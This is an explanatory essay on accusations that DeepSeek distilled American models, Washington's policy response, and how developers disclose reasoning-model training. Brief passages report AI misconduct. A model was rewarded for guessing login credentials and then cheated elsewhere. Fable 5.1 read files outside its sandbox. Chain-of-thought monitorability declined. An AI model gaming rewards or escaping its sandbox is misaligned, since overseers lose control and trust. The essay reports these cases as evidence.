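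It is hard to believe that DeepSeek trained directly on o1's long chains of thought, because OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of them. DeepSeek could have had o1-mini expand the summaries into long reasoning, as *O1 Replication Journey* did. But R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any fine-tuning examples, and several outside groups have repeated the method on other base models. Imitating o1 might therefore have saved DeepSeek some work, but the company had another way to train a model to reason at length.

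### What the Qwen2-Math experiment rules out

DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included web pages containing text generated by OpenAI models. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If the base model had learned to reason like an OpenAI model from those pages, R1-Zero's training might only have strengthened a skill copied from OpenAI.

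To test this, DeepSeek ran its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that is older than o1-preview and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, and the gap was similar on the 2025 exams.

The experiment shows that the method can work on a base model that has not been trained on a reasoning model's traces. It is also evidence against simple imitation of older chatbots. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same exams, so copying answers of that quality would not easily produce a model that scored 22.3%.

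Qwen2-Math's release date in August 2024 rules out only text written by o1 and its successors, so the model may still have learned from older OpenAI models through the web, as DeepSeek's base model did. DeepSeek compared the trained model with Alibaba's fine-tuned version but gave no score for the base model before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much that training added by itself. A test on Alibaba's model also can't show whether OpenAI's text contributed to the much larger gain in R1-Zero, which reached 77.9%, or what DeepSeek put into its own fine-tuning data.

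A cleaner test would apply the method to a large base model whose training text is entirely public and contains no output from OpenAI's models. Olmo 3's training text is public, but its developers added reasoning traces late in pretraining, so it would not be suitable.

DeepSeek probably did not build R1's reasoning on OpenAI's outputs, given the experiment, the replications and the difficulty of getting o1's traces. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some OpenAI-generated text reached the base model. No one has proven whether it also deliberately used OpenAI's chat models for other parts of the training.

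### Accusations about later models

OpenAI repeated its complaint on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories and reported activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. A Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge* says the distillation was meant to train R1's successor and used "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences.

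These charges are more specific than those of January 2025, but they mostly concern what DeepSeek did after R1. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports OpenAI's claim that the extraction had continued over the past year. Attempts to extract OpenAI's outputs in 2025 would make the accusation about 2024 somewhat more believable, but would not be enough to prove it.

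Anthropic's accusations from the same month have less to do with R1, since they concern Claude rather than OpenAI's models and name Moonshot and MiniMax along with DeepSeek. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). DeepSeek's published denial is about R1 and predates all these accusations, so it does not address them.

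Some writers have conflated the cases. In written testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so an attack in early 2025 would have come too late to be much use. Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote after the February disclosures that it was now clear DeepSeek's apparent efficiency had not rested on engineering alone, but the disclosures do not establish that for R1.

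A June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, used Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude in the later campaigns came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argued that even split among three companies, this would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". This overstates the gap. An equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS gives for R1's set, or 12 to 31 times the roughly 4.3 billion implied by DeepSeek's own figures. The equal split is also only an assumption, and the size of these campaigns is not evidence of how DeepSeek assembled R1's data.

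CNAS acknowledges that the effect of distillation is hard to measure. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and analysts have neither the model nor the data. Benchmark scores don't help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which may be because those skills are easy to extract or because Chinese developers chose to concentrate on them. CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour, reasoning that they would not go to such trouble in a fiercely competitive market if distillation didn't help. That inference is reasonable for the campaigns of 2026, but it can't be applied to R1 without evidence that DeepSeek ran such a campaign.

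### How similar the two methods are

OpenAI has disclosed enough since 2024 for a partial comparison.

| Part | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | Large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought | The same | Alike |
| Reward for reasoning tasks | Correct final answers | Outcomes, by Pachocki's general account; OpenAI has not disclosed how it checked them | Probably alike |
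| Learning algorithm | GRPO | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Imitation before the main reinforcement learning | Thousands of cleaned-up chains | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Training pressure on the chain itself | Rewards for keeping to one language and for safe content | Fine-tuning on chains that cite safety policies | Different |
| Tools | None in the published recipe | Practice in writing and running code | Different |
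| Answering a question | One long chain | One long chain | Alike |

The gpt-oss models make it more likely that o1, like R1, was trained to imitate some examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote in their August 2025 model card that it had trained them with reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those for o3. In its launch post, it described a stage of supervised fine-tuning and a stage of high-compute reinforcement learning, which is roughly how R1's training begins. But gpt-oss came out almost a year after o1-preview, "similar" is vague, and OpenAI did not name the algorithm. The gpt-oss weights are public, but they don't show which update rule produced them.

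R1's scores don't show whether DeepSeek used the same algorithm as OpenAI, because other developers got comparable results with different algorithms, PPO and Moonshot's variant of mirror descent.

The clearest difference is how the two companies treated the chain of thought. DeepSeek applied two of its rewards to R1's chain, while OpenAI, by Halstead and Westover's account, did not give the chain to its safety reward model. OpenAI wanted to keep the text suitable for monitoring, while DeepSeek wanted text that users could read. If DeepSeek had inside knowledge of OpenAI's method, one might expect it to have known about this precaution, though it could also have known and decided against it.

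The safety training also suggests that the two companies developed their methods separately. OpenAI taught its models to recall written policies, while DeepSeek relied on scores from a trained safety model. The companies converged on the part of the method that makes a model good at mathematics, where a simple recipe worked, but they handled other problems, such as safety, differently. Chen's phrase "some of the core ideas" fits this partial overlap.

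### The response in Washington

American policy has responded mainly to the later campaigns, although its advocates still cite R1. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memo, argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

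The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April 2026. Under the bill, the State Department would have to work out which foreign entities of concern are copying closed American models through extraction, and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a lobbying group's endorsement. Listed companies could then face blocking sanctions and be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283* (2026) that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031.

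Critics object to the bill's definition of extraction and to its standard of proof. As 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, private contracts that each company writes and can change at will. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also warn that the government could put a company on the list based on an AI developer's disclosures, without independent checks, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

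The first objection has some force because distillation is an ordinary technique. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as authorised when a company distills its own models or when a permissive licence allows it, and notes that abuse is hard to detect because each method it lists also has harmless uses. DeepSeek's licence permits training on R1's traces, while doing the same with o1 would break OpenAI's terms. A law can reasonably depend on permission, but the wording of a company's terms would then help determine who faces federal sanctions.

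The R1 case supports the critics' second point. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 without disclosing specific evidence, and within 15 months a witness presented the accusation to Congress as established fact. CNAS, by contrast, argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information and that the existing evidence is sufficient to treat distillation as a significant strategic threat. Its case is strongest for the campaigns that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described in detail. Even in those cases, each developer sees only the traffic on its own systems. Cloud companies that resell access to the models promise their customers privacy, so a campaign spread over several services may go undetected.

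The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. In October a bipartisan group introduced a milder bill, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models and recommended penalizing those responsible.

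## What developers publish about training since DeepSeek-R1

Several companies that release their models' weights have followed the example of DeepSeek's paper and described their reinforcement learning in some detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly have not. They publish long documents about testing and safeguards, but usually write less than a page about how they trained a model to reason.

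### Other open-weight developers in 2025

By the end of July 2025, three more companies had described their methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, published in May, described four training stages much like R1's. The first two were a cold start on long chains of thought and GRPO on checkable problems. The GRPO stage used only 3,995 problems and raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

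The French company Mistral published a paper on its reasoning model Magistral in June. Mistral also used GRPO, with changes similar to those in DAPO, and published how it calculated the reward. An attempt earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 more for a correct answer and another 0.1 for keeping to the user's language, and could lose up to 0.1 for excessive length. In July, Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 described how the model judged its own answers against written criteria on tasks that have no fixed check.

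R1 is only partly responsible for this openness, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were already publishing their methods when it came out. But it gave developers a common starting point. Mistral could name GRPO and list its changes, so readers could compare the two recipes. Like DeepSeek, these companies did not publish most of the problems they used for training.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would release some model weights and publish some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed and it wasn't the highest priority.

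On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, and the smaller has about 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify them and use them commercially.

In this release, OpenAI published the architecture and the weights, but not the training data, training code, reward, learning algorithm or training problems. The model card gives 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model without saying how many of them went to reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning added to other open models, but outsiders can't do the same here because OpenAI didn't release the base models.

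Google also releases the weights of its smaller models and keeps its larger Gemini models closed. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters with a thinking mode that writes a reasoning trace before the answer.

### The cards and reports of 2026

A system card or model card is a document a developer publishes with a model, mainly about its abilities and risks. The table compares recent cards from the three leading American companies with DeepSeek's technical reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash. It covers every part of the training recipe except compute.

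| Part | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | New, not built on an earlier model; size undisclosed | Shared with Mythos 5.1; size undisclosed | Mixture of experts; size undisclosed | Architecture described |
| Problems | Broad types of data | Broad types of data, with details of some faulty tasks | Reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data | Automatically generated tasks with reference solutions, and simulated environments |
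| Reward | "Grading" improved, no details | Undisclosed, apart from some faults | Undisclosed | Separate rewards for each subject, with length penalties |
| Learning algorithm | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | GRPO, then on-policy distillation |
| Sequence of stages | Undisclosed | Pretraining, then post-training | Pretraining, then post-training | Fine-tuning and GRPO for each specialist, then a merger |
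| Procedure at answer time | A long chain of thought | A chain of thought, with adjustable effort | A chain of thought | Three levels of effort, each trained with its own length limits |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs on training. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The o1 announcement contained nearly the same claims two years earlier. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but gives no details in its overview of the changes.

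Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 chips could do all of R1's reasoning training, about 147,000 chip-hours, in about an hour and a half. OpenAI's statement doesn't give Astra's total training compute, because it leaves out how long the chips ran. It also doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning.

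Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training in less than one of its roughly 210 pages. It names general sources of data and a "post-training and fine-tuning" process meant to produce the behaviour in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the model's values. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the equivalent section for the next version, released in November, had not meaningfully changed.

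Anthropic discloses more about training when it goes wrong. Part of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning took place in simulated computer environments, where the model operates software and is scored automatically. Some of these environments accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and the model then cheated in related ways in environments it had not been trained on. Anthropic audited every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future runs. This shows that automatic rewards now extend well beyond mathematics and code, and that a badly designed reward can teach a habit that spreads to other environments. DeepSeek published nothing as specific about R1's individual training tasks.

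Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards that the company issued or updated in 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Some give little detail about training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) advertises "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", but refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences as ingredients of post-training, but does not give their proportions.

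### DeepSeek's newer recipe

DeepSeek has kept naming its algorithms. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it describes training a separate specialist for each subject by fine-tuning and then GRPO, with settings close to those in its earlier papers. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the kind of mixed-reward stage that had ended R1's training with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns from a teacher's opinion of every token. In its usual form, training minimises

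$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>T</sub> the teacher, *q* the question and *y*<sub>t</sub> the token at position *t* of the student's attempt. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher only 30%, the term is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes that token less probable. If the student gave 20% and the teacher 40%, the term is −0.69 and the token becomes more probable. GRPO gives each attempt a single score, but this method scores each token, so it can separate useful steps from useless ones to the extent that the teacher's probabilities are good.

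The algorithm may no longer be the valuable part of a training recipe. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek writes that it introduced no new post-training algorithms and put almost all its effort into generating tasks, building environments and adjusting their difficulty. It credits this work with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is one developer's judgement of its own model, but it fits the earlier reproductions, in which different algorithms gave similar results and the choice of problems mattered a great deal. Knowing only that DeepSeek used GRPO and on-policy distillation is therefore less informative about V4.1-Flash than it would have been about R1.

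### The Transparency Index and peer review

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data, labour and computation behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A developer gets one point for each item it discloses adequately. Some companies submit a report, and the researchers gather the information themselves for the rest.

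In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The companies and questions had changed, which accounts for part of the fall, but some firms that appeared in both years also dropped steeply. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

DeepSeek had published more about its reinforcement learning than OpenAI but scored lower, because the index gives equal weight to many subjects, including energy use, data workers and what customers do with a model. A detailed training paper earns only a few points. Breadth also earns points on the data questions. For one indicator, companies state which of seven ways of acquiring data they use, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can count towards two of them, human annotation and model-generated data. Google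 answered with a list that began with web crawling and licensing. A company could satisfy that indicator without disclosing any of the rewards it used in training. The index measures general openness well but is a poor guide to whether anyone could repeat a training run.

Peer review would put more pressure on developers to explain their methods, as it did with DeepSeek's Nature article. The closest American counterpart may be Google DeepMind's November 2025 article in the same journal on AlphaProof, a specialised mathematics system that learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs for a proof-checking program. American developers still write and publish their own cards for the general-purpose reasoning models they sell, and no referee can delay publication until the developer adds a missing detail.

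### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act separates what a developer must tell the public from what it must tell regulators. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, among other things, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

An annex to the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training methods (including the reinforcement-learning recipe), their main design choices and the reasons for them, what they designed the model to optimise, and how much computation they used. Truthful documentation would cover most of what OpenAI withheld about o1. But developers have to provide it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and these bodies must keep trade secrets confidential.

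The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from its documentation duty unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. For R1's base model, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. European regulators may therefore have less right to ask how a model like R1 was trained than to ask how a closed competitor was.

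The public part covers only data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* cites a duty to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary, intended partly to help copyright holders. The template has fields for public datasets, licensed material, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for the reward or the algorithm.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI selected the highest range for the amount of text, more than 10 trillion tokens. That range would also cover DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, or ten times that amount. When asked for the most relevant websites it had crawled, OpenAI gave categories, such as patent repositories and government resources.

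The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI discloses that it trained Astra partly on text from its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also uses "specialized internal and third-party models" to generate data, which may include examples of reasoning. This is distillation in the broad sense. It isn't evidence of a breach like those OpenAI alleges against Chinese companies, because the summary doesn't identify the third-party models or the terms on which OpenAI uses them. OpenAI had not volunteered this information about synthetic data in the training section of Astra's system card.

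Google (2026) disclosed less new information. Its July summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family describes the training data in the same two sentences as its voluntary model card from eight months earlier.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) applied it in August, when the EU's enforcement powers began. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, had trouble finding many of the summaries and found none that listed the websites crawled. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an undated running count, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear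 to lack one. More developers now appear to comply, but the lab still describes the summaries as vague and incomplete.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets. The law mentions reinforcement learning only when it counts the computation used towards the threshold. Developers can comply without revealing anything about rewards or algorithms. They must also send the state assessments of internal use, which stay confidential.

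### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began giving some outsiders access to information they would not publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

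Such evaluators can check a company's claims without revealing its methods to competitors. They can probably publish only limited details about training, since the recipe is one of the most obvious things for a company to call confidential. Other researchers then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions because they can't repeat the work.

Both companies also released a new kind of figure. In a post of 22 November titled "Perplexity and Intelligence", OpenAI published the record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss and the related measure called perplexity are

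$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the loss fell from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, perplexity would fall from 1.65 to 1.49, roughly as if the model were choosing among fewer equally likely tokens. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

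OpenAI's figure is valuable evidence about the speed of progress, of a kind companies rarely release, but it reveals almost nothing about method. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which outsiders can't obtain, so they can't repeat the test. The figure also describes base models before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who published his company's figures on 4 December, objected to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development on this measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the part of training they disclose least about.

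### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Within five months of R1's release, Alibaba and Mistral had both published models trained with GRPO, which they could learn from DeepSeek's papers. A company that has spent months finding out what works therefore has little commercial reason to share it with competitors. But if DeepSeek is right that tasks and environments now account for the gains, a developer could name its algorithm and the general form of its rewards and still keep the more valuable part private, which is roughly what DeepSeek already does.

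Fear of misuse is a better argument against releasing weights or dangerous training tasks than against describing a general method. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested the danger by training the larger one, partly with reinforcement learning, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had not rated as highly dangerous in either field. That was reassuring about one model in 2025, but it is much less reassuring about an open model as capable as today's best, to which anyone could apply the same published methods.

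Anthropic's argument about racing has become more serious since then. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that recent models can speed up their own development, so it had limited Claude's help with building leading language models. It wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms. By September, its safeguards were sending some AI research requests to an older model. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate from early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If that is right, a published improvement in training could help competitors sooner than it would have in 2024. It is less clear how much secrecy delays competitors, because DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview.

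One reason to publish training details is to let outsiders check what developers claim about risk. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but outsiders can't investigate whether a change in the rewards caused this without knowing what the rewards were. Companies' own tests also miss problems. Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

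Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos 5, check that card's alignment section against internal discussions. Anthropic told the model that it wanted to be as open as possible without revealing competitively sensitive information or drawing attention to ways of misusing Claude. Mythos 5 judged the section accurate but had reservations about what Anthropic chose to include, and mentioned two more incidents that the card describes only in general terms. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. A review by a company's own model is a weak substitute for an independent audit, but publishing the model's reservations was more candid than omitting them.

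Publishing methods and models has also led to better research. Liu and colleagues could find the biases in GRPO because DeepSeek had published its formula, and the experiments with random rewards needed open models. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot run the same checks on o1 or Astra.

Developers could provide much of this benefit without publishing the whole recipe. Whether any reward depended on the content of the chain of thought is probably the most useful fact for judging how far to trust monitoring. A developer could state this for each model in one sentence without helping a competitor much. Pachocki's essay comes close to such a statement, but it describes a general aim over two years and several generations of models.
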